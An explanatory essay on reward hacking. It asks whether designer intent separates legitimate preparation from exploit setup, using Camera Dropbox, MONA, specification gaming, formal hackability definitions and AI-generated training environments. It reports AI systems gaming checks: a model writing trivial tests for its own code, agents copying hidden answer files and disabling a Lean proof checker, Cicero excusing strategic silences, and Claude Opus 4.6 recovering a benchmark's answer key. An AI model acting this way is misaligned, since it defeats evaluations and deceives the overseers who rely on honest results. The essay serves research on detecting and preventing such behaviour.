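# Designer intent as the line between legitimate preparation and setting up a reward exploit

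## What is the difference between preparing for a task and setting up an exploit?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a high numerical score. Many of these actions earn nothing at first and pay off only later. Some are legitimate preparation, which raises the later score by advancing the task as its designers intended. Others are exploit setup, which makes it possible to score later in a way the designers did not want, or increases the score from doing so. An agent that never took an unrewarded step could do very little, so a developer who wants to discourage exploit setup needs a way to tell it from legitimate preparation, preferably before the exploit happens. One proposal distinguishes them by designer intent, which is what the designers wanted the agent to achieve and how, whether or not they wrote it down.

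### Reward, return and reward hacking

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning (2018), divides the problem into an agent and an environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the current state and chooses an action, and the environment responds with a new state and a number, the reward. The full sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. Tasks with a natural end, such as a game or a trip through a maze, divide into episodes, and the sum of the rewards over an episode is the return. The agent learns to maximise its expected return, which may mean giving up reward at the next step.

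This is why preparation can be worthwhile. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, a battery-powered robot collects empty cans in an office. It gets a reward of 1 for each can, −3 if its battery goes flat and someone has to rescue it, and 0 for going to the charger. When the battery is low, recharging can still be the best choice, since it removes the risk of the −3 and lets the robot go on searching afterwards.

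Sutton and Barto advise designers not to reward intermediate steps directly. A chess program, for example, should earn reward for winning and not for capturing pieces, because it might otherwise learn to capture pieces even when that loses the game. In their view, the reward should specify what the designers want, not how the agent should get it. This is good advice for designers who hope an agent will find strategies they had not thought of, but a reward that follows it doesn't specify which means they would accept.

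Reward hacking is getting high reward through behaviour the designers did not want. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts the known cases into two overlapping groups. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the agent follows the scoring rules without achieving their purpose. In the second, the scoring may be reasonable, but a bug or omission in the environment lets the agent get round the challenge.

### Single-step and multi-step reward hacking

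*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines single-step reward hacking as taking an undesired action and receiving a high reward for it. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent achieves a high return by following an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for that return. Exploit setup is a step in multi-step hacking that the high return depends on but that could not have produced the return alone.

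One of their experiments allows both. A language model first writes ten tests for a small programming problem, then writes code to pass them. It earns reward in the first step for valid, correct tests, however easy, and in the second for the share of those tests its code passes. Code that recognises each test input and returns a stored answer is a single-step hack, since it works whatever the tests are. Ordinary reinforcement learning led the model to a different trick. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then submitted a function that returned its input unchanged. That function would have failed proper tests, and the easy tests earned no coding reward until a function passed them.

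Whether a hack is single-step or multi-step depends on what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues end a step whenever the agent gets a reward, or a response from the environment that could affect what it does next. If the model had submitted its tests and code together, the same trick would have been a single-step hack.

In *MONA managed myopia with approval feedback*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah (2025) consider the multi-step kind more dangerous because an early action can interfere with the sensors or evaluations that later rewards rely on, and a long plan can lead to situations that no human has experience judging. A single action is usually less able to do either. They describe this as an assumption of their approach, and the paper concedes that a very long or consequential single step is also hard to evaluate.

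Long exploit attempts also occur outside purpose-built experiments. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks that take agents hours, several ran to at least 30 or 40 steps, though no exploit attempt on the benchmark earned any reward.

### The Camera Dropbox gridworld

Farquhar and colleagues also built Camera Dropbox, an environment much smaller than a software task, to test a training method against multi-step hacking. Software tasks are too complex for a reader to follow a hack step by step. Camera Dropbox is a gridworld, a board of cells where the agent moves one cell at a time. In most of their experiments, the board is four cells by four and holds two boxes that the agent can push. The bottom left corner has a hole, and a camera at the right end of the bottom row points along the row towards it.

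Each box that goes into the hole earns a reward of 1, and every step subtracts 0.01. The episode ends when the camera detects a box going in, or after 50 steps. The designers want the agent to push in one box. But a box in the bottom row blocks the camera's view, so an agent can park one box there, push the other into the hole undetected, and then push in the parked box as well, earning the reward twice.

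The idea comes from *A toy model of the control problem* (Armstrong, 2015), where the incentive was much weaker. In Camera Dropbox, the second box earns a full point. Armstrong's robot could earn a reward of 1 only once, and each box in the hole had a 0.99 chance of triggering it, so a second box raised the chance only to 0.9999. That gain of 0.0099 is less than the penalty for one step in Camera Dropbox, but Armstrong made the step penalty tiny.

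The number of steps in each plan depends on the starting positions. Suppose the intended route takes 5 steps and the exploit takes 12. The intended route then returns 1 − 5 × 0.01 = 0.95, and the exploit returns 2 − 12 × 0.01 = 1.88.

More generally, if the intended route takes *n* steps and the exploit takes *m*, the exploit has the higher return whenever

2 − 0.01*m* > 1 − 0.01*n*, that is, whenever *m* − *n* < 100.

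So the exploit returns more than the honest route if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps (at exactly 100, the two tie). It always takes fewer, because episodes are limited to 50 steps. The slowest exploit that fits into an episode returns 1.50, and the quickest honest route returns less than 1.

Farquhar and colleagues also wrote down a second reward that captures what they wanted: 1 for the first box and −1 for every box after it. They used it to measure the agent's behaviour and kept it from the agent. A function of this sort is the true reward, and the reward the agent actually learns from is the proxy. With the same cost per step, the two rewards put the plans in opposite orders:

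| Plan | Steps | Boxes in the hole | Return under the proxy | Return under the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended route | 5 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Exploit | 12 | 2 | 1.88 | −0.12 |

As long as the camera has a clear view, at most one box can go in before the episode ends, and the two rewards match on every trajectory. The flaw in the proxy makes no difference until the agent blocks the camera. Camera Dropbox therefore falls into both groups in *AI Finds A Way*, because the reward gives credit for a box nobody wanted and the environment lets the agent disable the camera that would have prevented it.

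The exploit also meets the condition for a multi-step hack. Without the blocking push, the first box ends the episode and the agent scores once. If no second box follows, the blocking push lowers the agent's return, because the camera doesn't detect the first box going in and the episode runs to its limit, so the agent finishes with 1 − 0.50 = 0.50.

A commenter on Armstrong's post asked why anyone would give a robot a bad reward when a correct one was easy to write. The objection is fair for a toy example like this, because the true reward above takes one line. Farquhar and colleagues argue that larger tasks, such as holding a conversation or operating a computer, are so open-ended that designers can hardly write a reward that matches everything they intend, and that the policies with the highest return will then tend to exploit the difference.

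Farquhar and colleagues found that agents learn the exploit both with an exact planning method and with a neural network. Heath (2026) used their released neural network results in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* and reported that ordinary reinforcement learning led to reward hacking in 91.5 per cent of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent.

### One push, two plans

Suppose a box starts one cell above and one cell to the right of the hole. The agent pushes it down into the bottom row, right beside the hole, and receives the usual −0.01 for a step. On the intended route, the agent then walks around to the right of the box and pushes it into the hole, but on the exploit route it leaves the box there, because the box now blocks the camera, and goes to fetch the other one. The two trajectories can be identical through the first push, including the reward.

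The value the agent learns for the push does not distinguish the two plans either. Value iteration, the exact planning method, works backwards from the end of an episode and gives each position the best return still available from it. Suppose the push is the second step of both plans. Three steps then remain on the intended route, for a return of 1 − 0.03 = 0.97, and ten remain on the exploit, for a return of 2 − 0.10 = 1.90. Value iteration keeps the larger figure. The push gets a high value because it leads to more reward later, as a trip to the charger does for the can-collecting robot.

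Another commenter on Armstrong's post proposed a simple fix, which was to end the episode whenever something blocks the camera. In Camera Dropbox, that rule would stop the exploit, but it would also stop an honest agent that pushed its box down into the bottom row on the way to the hole, because that route blocks the camera too. The honest agent would have to push the box left first and then down, which is a detour from some starting positions.

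Coding agents present a similar difficulty. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) found that in runs that end in a hack, the agent tends to begin by inspecting the program that will check its work and looking over the test files, and exploits them afterwards. About 54 per cent of the signal its detector found in these runs came from the first fifth of the run, so their opening steps differ on average from those of honest runs. But a conscientious programmer also reads the tests before writing any code, and an average difference between groups of runs does not show why an agent read the tests in a particular run. A stretch of honest work does not rule out a later hack either. In *BenchShield* (2026), a study of cheating on agent benchmarks, the median first attempt to cheat came 60 per cent of the way through the run.

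Farquhar and colleagues faced the same uncertainty in their test-writing experiment. They asked a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning for a function that capitalises the first and last letter of every word in a text. The model wrote ten tests, nine using single words and one using an empty string, so none checked a sentence. This was before the training curves clearly showed any hacking. Farquhar and colleagues suggest only that the narrow tests might have been a first sign of it, and the model might equally have been mediocre at writing tests.

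In the gridworld, an observer can tell which plan a push belonged to by watching what the agent does next. An agent on the intended route walks round the box and pushes it into the hole, while one following the exploit goes to fetch the other box. But this does not explain why the push is legitimate preparation in one plan and setup for an exploit in the other. Both plans consist of pushing boxes towards a hole and obey the rules of the environment as written, and the exploit earns more of the reward the designers chose to give.

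## What does the designer-intent definition say?

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits preparation and exploit setup in the same way, because its objective has no term for how a later reward comes about. Farquhar and colleagues write the objective in a standard form. In state *sᵢ*, the agent should choose the action *aᵢ* that maximises

*r*(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*) + E[ *r*(*sᵢ₊₁*, *aᵢ₊₁*) + … + *r*(*s_T*, *a_T*) ].

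The first term is the reward for the action itself. The second is the total reward the agent can expect from then until the last step, *T*. (Their version can also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which makes no difference here.)

For the can-collecting robot with a low battery, going to the charger adds 0 to the first term and increases the second. For the language model that writes its own tests, writing ten trivial tests gives the same first term as writing ten thorough ones, but a larger second term. Farquhar and colleagues define an agent as having an incentive to control something if it could get a higher return by setting it directly. They prove that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has this incentive over every later state and reward in the episode. The battery's charge and the contents of the test file are both later states.

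No analysis of the rewards alone can separate an exploit from the intended task. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm whose designers wanted it to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm turned the red block upside down. A designer who wanted the arm to turn blocks over could have written the same reward. The states, actions and rewards would be identical in the two projects, so a rule that used only those would classify both the same way and be wrong about one of them.

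Researchers already judge exploits differently depending on what they want from the agent. Krakovna and colleagues point out that when Atari games serve as a test of learning algorithms, it doesn't matter whether an agent succeeds through a loophole, and finding one is even a good sign. For someone who needs an agent to stack blocks, finding a loophole instead is a problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) makes a similar point about an agent that finds a bug in its reward function, noting that from the agent's side, exploiting the bug is "a valid strategy like any other".

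### The two conditions

The designer-intent definition adds the missing information. A step is exploit setup if it meets both of these conditions:

- The reward condition: the step raises the agent's expected return.
- The intent condition: the step departs from what the designers meant.

"Raises" needs a comparison, most naturally with the other actions available to the agent in the same state. The increase must also come from rewards at later steps, because otherwise every single-step hack would count as setup.

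The two conditions give four combinations:

| | In line with what the designers meant | Departs from what the designers meant |
|---|---|---|
| Raises expected return | Legitimate preparation: a robot with a low battery goes to the charger | Exploit setup: a model writes the same easy test ten times before writing its code |
| Does not raise expected return | Unrewarded good work: a model writes varied tests that are hard to pass | Mistake: a cleaning robot puts a wet mop in an electrical socket |

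Training tends to remove mistakes like the wet mop, an example from Amodei and colleagues, because they earn no reward. It also tends to remove good work that goes unrewarded, such as writing thorough tests, which only make the later coding reward harder to earn. A model that learns to write easy tests therefore also learns not to write thorough ones.

### Four meanings of "departs"

We can check the reward condition by calculation, given an environment and a way of behaving in it. The intent condition is harder to apply because it doesn't specify what the step has to depart from. Published descriptions of reward hacking suggest at least four possibilities.

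One meaning of designer intent is the plan the designers had in mind. Amodei and colleagues write that reward hacks can lead to "coherent but unanticipated behavior", which suggests that the problem is what the designers failed to foresee. On this reading, a step departs from their intent if it was not part of that plan.

Designer intent also covers the means the designers would permit. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that gets its reward "without completing the task as intended by the human designer", and compare it to a student who copies the answers to a homework assignment. The comparison fits two objections equally well, one to how the student got the answers, even if they are right, and one to the outcome, because the student learned nothing. *BenchShield* describes a clearer case. An agent had to work out which records in a telecom dataset belonged together. It found the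 public repository the task came from, downloaded the hidden answer files and converted them into the required format. The result was correct and earned full reward, but the agent got it by a prohibited method.

Krakovna and colleagues formally define specification gaming as behavior that satisfies the literal specification "without achieving the intended outcome". A clear example is the agent that turns the red block upside down instead of putting it on the blue one.

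Farquhar and colleagues define reward hacking as achieving a high reward in a way the designer "would not want if they understood". This covers cases where the designers had no view because they never imagined the behaviour, and cases where they approve of it only because they misunderstand it.

The readings often agree, which may be why authors move between them without comment. Amodei and colleagues also describe a hack as a solution that "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent", and that phrase is compatible with all four. They come apart in other cases. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that has to move a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water because the vase is in its way. The box arrives, and nobody had told the robot to spare the vase. The verdicts on this case and the two before it are:

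| Case | Pictured plan | Permitted means | Intended outcome | Informed wishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the Lego block over | Departs | Complies | Departs | Departs |
| Downloading the hidden answers | Departs | Departs | Complies | Departs |
| Knocking over the vase | Departs | Complies | Complies | Departs |

Some of these entries depend on how broadly one describes the task. If the intended outcome was "the box across the room and everything else undamaged", the robot with the vase fails that test too. Amodei and colleagues treat the vase as a negative side effect and keep such effects separate from reward hacking. A definition based on informed wishes covers both, so a robot that knocks the vase aside early on to clear its path would count as setting up an exploit. A developer who wants to prevent both may accept this, but it is broader than the ordinary meaning of the term.

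### Move 37

The reading based on the pictured plan is too broad in a more serious way. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. Go players learn to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, recalls in an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* that some thought the operator had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, who was watching with colleagues in London, remembers them discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be for the next hour or two.

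AlphaGo's Move 37 paid off only later in the game, and nobody had foreseen it. Everybody accepts it as a brilliant move, and Silver says the idea is now part of Go knowledge. Yet it would count as setting up an exploit if the definition covered every departure from the plan the designers had pictured. Such a definition would also cover the unforeseen strategies that designers hope for when they reward a result and leave the method open.

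Move 37 counts as legitimate under the other three readings, because it was legal, it helped to win the game, and the designers were delighted with it once they understood it. But they understood it only afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues say that a human overseer could not have predicted how advantageous the move was, and they attribute its success to the reward in Go being perfectly specified. AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win, and they rewarded it for winning. When the reward may be flawed, a strategy that nobody understands could be a discovery or an exploit, and Farquhar and colleagues argue that people cannot be relied on to tell which.

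Whether designers would accept a kind of preparation also depends on the task. Diplodocus, an agent from Meta AI, plays a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players cannot talk to each other. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that it once repeatedly supported his units for no tactical benefit, which seemed to signal friendship. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, it attacked. Winning trust to prepare for an attack is part of Diplomacy, but an agent that won an overseer's trust to escape later scrutiny would be setting up an exploit.

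### A spectrum of unexpected solutions

Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 and the upside-down block at opposite ends of a spectrum of unexpected solutions, and concede that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". The spectrum runs from correct specifications, under which an agent's creativity produces something desirable, to flawed ones, under which it can produce gaming. But a specification is correct only if it matches what the designers wanted, so placing a solution on the spectrum requires already knowing their intent. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) contrast Move 37 with an agent that exploits a bug in its simulator, and conclude that an agent needs to understand its user's intentions to tell such outcomes apart.

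Cicero, Meta AI's agent for the full game of Diplomacy, falls somewhere in the middle. Players in this version negotiate in ordinary language, and Cicero's developers set it up so that its messages matched its plans. According to Zijlstra, it got round this restriction by often sending no message to an ally when it planned a move the ally would dislike. If it still planned to work with that player, it would often apologise in the next round for not seeing their message in time. The excuse usually worked unless Cicero used it repeatedly on the same player.

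Zijlstra says there was a strategic reason for the honesty, since a player who often lies loses the others' trust. If that was the developers' only reason, Cicero's well-timed silence and plausible excuse served their purpose, but if they also wanted an agent that did not mislead people, Cicero had found a loophole. The record of the game is the same in both cases, so it does not show what the developers intended.

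An earlier collection, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, deliberately leaves out such cases. It calls specification gaming a "somewhat vague category" and includes behaviour that is clearly a hack, but excludes solutions that are merely suboptimal. This is sensible for a list of examples, but a developer who has to decide how to treat every step of a training run must also judge the unclear steps.

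### Does the label belong to the step or the plan?

The intent condition refers to a step, but the judgement behind it is often about a whole plan. Farquhar and colleagues define a multi-step hack by an undesired strategy, not by an undesired step. In their coding experiment, each easy test is correct and might belong in a good set of tests. The problem is that all ten are easy and the code has to pass no others. *BenchShield* also takes an ordered sequence as its unit, from what the agent could observe or change to the reward it received.

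Some setup steps do depart from the designer's intent on their own. In another *BenchShield* case, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks proofs. The agent switched on a debugging option that skips this check, then submitted an invalid proof and earned full reward. Switching on the option was setup, because it earned nothing by itself. An observer could still have objected to it before seeing the invalid proof, because someone who asks for a checked proof does not want the checker disabled.

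A workable version of the definition would cover steps that depart from intent on their own and steps that a departing plan depends on. But a departing plan also depends on ordinary steps. The agent in the Lean task had to open the project's files, as an honest agent would, and it would be odd to call that exploit setup. Farquhar and colleagues' definition does not settle this, because it requires only that at least two steps be jointly necessary for the high return. One could reserve the label for steps that help the exploit more than they help the intended plan, but this requires a comparison with a plan the agent did not follow.

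An agent may also prepare an exploit and never carry it out. The agent in the Lean task had earlier tried to edit a stored build cache, but it abandoned the attempt, and the edit had no effect on the result. *BenchShield* finds a violation only when the record of a run shows that the agent used a forbidden route. A task that merely leaves such a route open may deserve a warning, but the agent has done nothing wrong. The telecom task, for example, also had an honest run that worked from the data provided and earned the same reward as the run that copied the answers. *SWE-Marathon* counts attempts separately from exploits. It audited 20 tasks and found at least one attempt in 15 and at least one exploit in 10, although none of the exploits earned reward.

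An unused setup can still meet the two conditions, because the reward condition concerns expected return. Suppose a step lowers the agent's reward by 0.01 but gives it a 30 per cent chance of completing a hack that yields a reward of 1. The step raises the expected return by 0.30 − 0.01 = 0.29, even in runs where the hack fails.

It is less clear whether an agent meets the reward condition when it creates an opening it would never use. The opening raises the highest return available to the agent, but not the return it can expect from its own behaviour, so the answer depends on which of these "expected return" means. In a similar case, Amodei and colleagues would rather a cleaning robot kept its water bucket away from delicate electronic equipment, "even if it never intends to use the water". A benchmark operator only has to decide whether a score is valid and can ignore an abandoned attempt,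 but a developer who wants to discourage setup has more reason to count it, since the next attempt may succeed.

### The agent's own purpose

The definition depends on what the designers intended, not on the agent's own purpose, so it can be applied to very simple agents. A program that learns to block a camera by working backwards through a table of values has no purpose in any ordinary sense, but its steps can still raise its return and depart from what its designers intended.

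It also means an evaluator doesn't have to trust the agent's account of itself. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) studies what it calls implicit reward hacking, in which a model's written reasoning looks plausible but is fabricated and hides the exploit. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) includes instructions for a judge to score responses from 0 to 10 for reward hacking, going by what a response does and disregarding what it claims to do.

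Purpose is hard to leave out completely, though. The same instructions describe a middle range of responses where it is unclear whether "correctness is incidental or engineered". Engineering a result implies a purpose, so the judge must still form a view of what the response was meant to do.

Because the definition ignores purpose, it doesn't separate exploitation from error. A model that writes narrow tests because it is bad at writing tests gets the same label as one that writes them to make its next task easy, if the tests raise its return. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) compares the first kind of model to a child learning the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, who may put a larger disk on a smaller one even after hearing the rules. It gives two reasons to think the hacks it observed were deliberate. Some models acknowledged the rules in their reasoning before breaking them and dismissed legitimate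 alternatives. Also, a model that had hacked once in a run almost always did so again.

A developer would probably want to respond differently to a model that misunderstood the task than to one that understood it and chose the exploit anyway. Clearer instructions or more practice might help the first model but are unlikely to help the second. The definition identifies the steps that training should not reinforce, but the developer needs other evidence to find out why the model took them.

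### The formal definition of hackability

A mathematical definition might seem to avoid these ambiguities. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal one. It compares policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each state. Let *J₁*(π) be the expected return of a policy π under one reward function, and *J₂*(π) its expected return under another. For a particular environment and set of policies, the two reward functions are hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

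*J₁*(π) < *J₁*(π′) and *J₂*(π) > *J₂*(π′).

A proxy and a true reward function are hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders, as they do in Camera Dropbox. If no such pair exists, they are unhackable, and a policy change that increases the proxy return can never decrease the true return.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose its owner values each clean room at 1, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. If the proxy leaves out the kitchen ([1, 1, 0]), the proxy and the true reward are unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If the proxy also leaves out the bedroom ([1, 0, 0]), they are hackable, because cleaning only the attic beats cleaning the other two rooms by 1 to 0 on the proxy but loses by 1 to 2 on the true reward.

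Even the safe proxy fails if the robot can act at random. If the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic and cleans nothing else, its expected return is 0.5 under both rewards. If it cleans only the kitchen, it gets 0 under the proxy [1, 1, 0] and 1 under the true reward. The coin toss therefore has a higher return than cleaning the kitchen under the proxy but a lower one under the true reward, so the pair is hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. Over a finite set of policies, such as those that never act at random, less trivial unhackable pairs always exist.

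This is a very demanding standard, and Skalse and colleagues say it is arguably too strict. One reason is that it counts a policy with a low proxy return and a high true return as readily as the reverse, although an agent is unlikely to find such a policy by maximising the proxy. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They also stress that hacking is far from guaranteed even when a pair is hackable. The definition applies to pairs of reward functions, so it does not classify individual steps as preparation or setup.

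It also takes the true reward as given. In another version of the cleaning example, the proxy is [1, 1, 1] and the owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2. The proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair as long as the robot doesn't act at random. If the kitchen is worth 3 to the owner, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, while the owner values them at only 2.5. The only difference between the two cases is what the owner wants.

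So the true reward is the designer's intent expressed as numbers, and later papers also describe it as what the designer wants or intends. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls a reward misspecified to the extent that it fails to match its "designer's actual preferences". *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) summarises Skalse and colleagues' definition as relative to an "intended true objective".

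The formal definition also doesn't settle which of the four readings to use, because it works with different true reward functions. A true reward that scores only the final result corresponds to the intended outcome. The true reward in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* also checks that the reasoning behind an answer is complete and sound, so it covers the permitted means too.

### Laidlaw's definition

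In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object that almost no realistic proxy could pass Skalse and colleagues' test. They also want to exclude rewards that were never reasonable. An agent that maximises the exact opposite of the true reward will do badly, but nobody would call that hacking a proxy.

Their definition adds a base policy, a reference way of behaving in the environment. A reward function qualifies as a proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy:

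*J*(π, *R*) < *J*(π_base, *R*),

where *R* is the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The designers want short commutes and use average speed as a proxy, which works well for ordinary human driving. After training on the proxy, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway sped up while the cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward, the negative of total commute time, was about −57,400, compared with −2,280 for a base policy modelled on human drivers.

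In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk on the paper, Laidlaw (2025) says that the base policy may represent behaviour the designer had in mind when writing the reward. This behaviour then sets a minimum for the true return, and an agent may depart from that behaviour by any amount if its true return is no lower. Move 37 passes this test because playing unlike a human did not make AlphaGo less likely to win.

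Designer intent now enters the definition twice, through the true reward and through the base policy, and the choice of base policy can determine whether a behavior counts as reward hacking. The exploit in Camera Dropbox has a true return of −0.12 if it takes 12 steps. It is reward hacking relative to a base policy that follows the intended route and returns 0.95. But suppose the base policy gets a single box into the hole in only one episode out of five, always on the 50th and last step. Its average true return is 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × (−0.50) = −0.30, so the exploit is an improvement over it.

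## What if the designers never said what they meant?

Both formal definitions need a true reward, and writing one requires knowing what the designers wanted. Often the only record of that is a task description and a reward, neither of which covers the step in question. The designers may have had a view about that step but not written it down, they may have had only a general purpose that leaves the case open, or they may never have thought of the case. An agent in training sees the same gap in all three situations, which makes it hard to know how to act, but the designer-intent definition gives a different kind of answer in each.

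### Three kinds of silence

The designers of Camera Dropbox wanted only one box in the hole but did not tell the agent. If asked about the second box, they would have given a clear answer. Designers leave other views unwritten because they seem too obvious to mention. Someone who asks for a computer-checked proof doesn't add that the checker should stay switched on. In these cases, the definition gives a definite answer, but someone with only the task and the reward can't see it. They would need other evidence, such as the designers' notes or their other work.

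When designers had only a general purpose in mind, there is less intent to discover. Suppose a company wants satisfied customers and rewards a support agent for high ratings at the end of a conversation. The agent learns to offer a small discount in its first message, which raises the rating later. A sales manager could say that the discount satisfies customers, while a finance manager could say that it buys ratings. Both can appeal to the company's purpose. If they asked the people who set up the reward, those people would have to make a new decision because they hadn't already made one. The definition still gives an answer here, but people can dispute it.

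The designers' purpose may cover a case they never thought of. Nobody at DeepMind had pictured Move 37, but they wanted AlphaGo to win by legal play, and that goal was precise enough to show that the move was legitimate. When the purpose doesn't cover an unforeseen case, the only reading of intent that still applies is what the designers would want if they knew the facts, and that may have no single answer. Their reaction could depend on whether they first heard about the high score or the risk, and two designers with the same facts might disagree. The definition may then give no answer, because no fact about the designers settles the question.

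People's wider values fill most of these gaps. Designers would object to a wet mop touching an electrical socket even if they had never thought about it, so complete gaps are probably rare for dangerous or destructive steps. These values give less guidance on steps that are merely odd, such as arranging files in an unusual way before a test, because designers may have no strong feelings about them until they see the result.

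### Environments generated by AI

Developers now produce many training tasks automatically, and perhaps no person has read a given task or formed a view of it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report on a language model, describes an agent that built 1,827 training environments, along with their tools, tasks and solutions. The report lists 4,417 tasks for general-purpose agents in which both the environment and the prompt were synthetic. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a similar process for tasks that agents carry out on a command line. A language model drafted tasks from real examples, and a construction agent turned the drafts into thousands of environments with test scripts. In another GLM-5 pipeline, which starts from web pages, the agent that constructs a task is also the first to evaluate it.

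The people who set up such a pipeline do have a general purpose. They want tasks that are correct, hard enough and useful for training. But this says little about whether an agent working on one particular task may, for example, edit a configuration file before running the tests. One could instead look for the intent in what the generating models produced. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives a detailed account of how its coding tasks come about:

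1. One agent picks a starting point in an existing software project, designs several changes to make and decides what the tests should check.
2. Another agent builds the environment, writes the tests and the task description, and removes anything that would give away the solution.
3. Several agents attempt the task.
4. An inspecting agent reviews the environment and the attempts, looking for errors, mismatches between the tests and the description, and ways to hack the reward.
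5. If it finds problems, a repair agent fixes them and the task goes through the checks again.

The inspecting agent needs a standard for what counts as a hack. It can use the task description and what it learned in training about what people usually want from such a task. Its judgment may well match what a human reviewer would have said, but it is a prediction of human intent, and no human may have formed a view of that task. The model also learned to construct tasks by training on a reward, which was based on how difficult and correct its tasks were, and that reward may be flawed too.

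In *WorkFactory*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) go further and write the intent down. Their system generated about 120,000 descriptions of professional work, which they call intents, from lists of occupations, documented skills and real work products. A language model checked whether each one was coherent and realistic. The system then built the files and instructions for each task, and another model tried to carry it out. If missing or contradictory information blocked the attempt, the system repaired the task, and a reviewer compared the repair with the original intent to make sure the essential work was still there. This produced 112,686 tasks. Zeng and colleagues used them to collect demonstrations for a model to imitate, so there was no reward to exploit, but a developer could keep the same kind of record of intent for reinforcement learning.

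A written record of the designers' intent would help with disputes about what a task was for. It would still leave gaps, because the intent does not settle "legitimate open choices", and the model attempting each task has to distinguish these from defects. A record written and reviewed by models shows what the company wanted only as far as the company would endorse it.

Automatic generation also creates situations that no one intended. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), a study of model-generated websites for training web agents, an agent could complete only 48.6 per cent of the tasks in the raw environments, but 90.7 per cent after three rounds of repair. Suppose the checkout button in a generated shop doesn't work, and an agent reaches the confirmation page by typing its address. The agent may be working around a fault, as a resourceful customer would, or skipping the purchase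 it was supposed to make. If the model that built the shop did not plan the fault and no person has seen it, it is hard to say whose intent would determine which of these the agent is doing.

Designers can avoid this uncertainty for hacks they choose in advance. The environments in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) contain deliberate vulnerabilities, and the designers list the actions that count as exploiting them, so a program can detect each one without interpreting the agent's behaviour. The designers thus state their intent before the agent acts, but hacks not on the list remain as unclear as before.

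### The BrowseComp case

BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are on the web but hard to find. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports BrowseComp results from a set-up in which one agent delegates work to others that can search the web, fetch pages and run code. This was a test, not a training run, so the score did not change the model, but we can treat it as the reward when we apply the definition.

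Claude Opus 4.6 got its answers to two questions from the benchmark's own answer key, according to *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder. The model began with ordinary searches, in one case processing around 30 million tokens (pieces of text) across dozens of sites and twelve languages. After hundreds of searches failed, it began to examine the question, which was so specific that it might have come from a test. It went through known benchmarks, ruling one out after checking 122 of its questions, and eventually identified BrowseComp. It found the benchmark's protected answers, looked for another copy when its tools could not read the first, and recovered all 1,266. It confirmed one of its two answers with a normal web search and submitted the other directly.

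The two cases were part of a larger correction. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that an improved detection system had flagged 11 unintended solutions in the multi-agent results. It blocked the sources of the leaked answers and ran those problems again, and the model still got 8 of the 11 right. Losing three answers out of 1,266 lowers the score by 0.24 percentage points, which matches the correction from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, the score would have been about 85.94 per cent. It used that stricter rule for a single-agent version of the test, marking three flagged answers wrong without a second run. The stricter rule penalises the model for how it got an answer without testing, as a second run does, whether it could have got there as intended.

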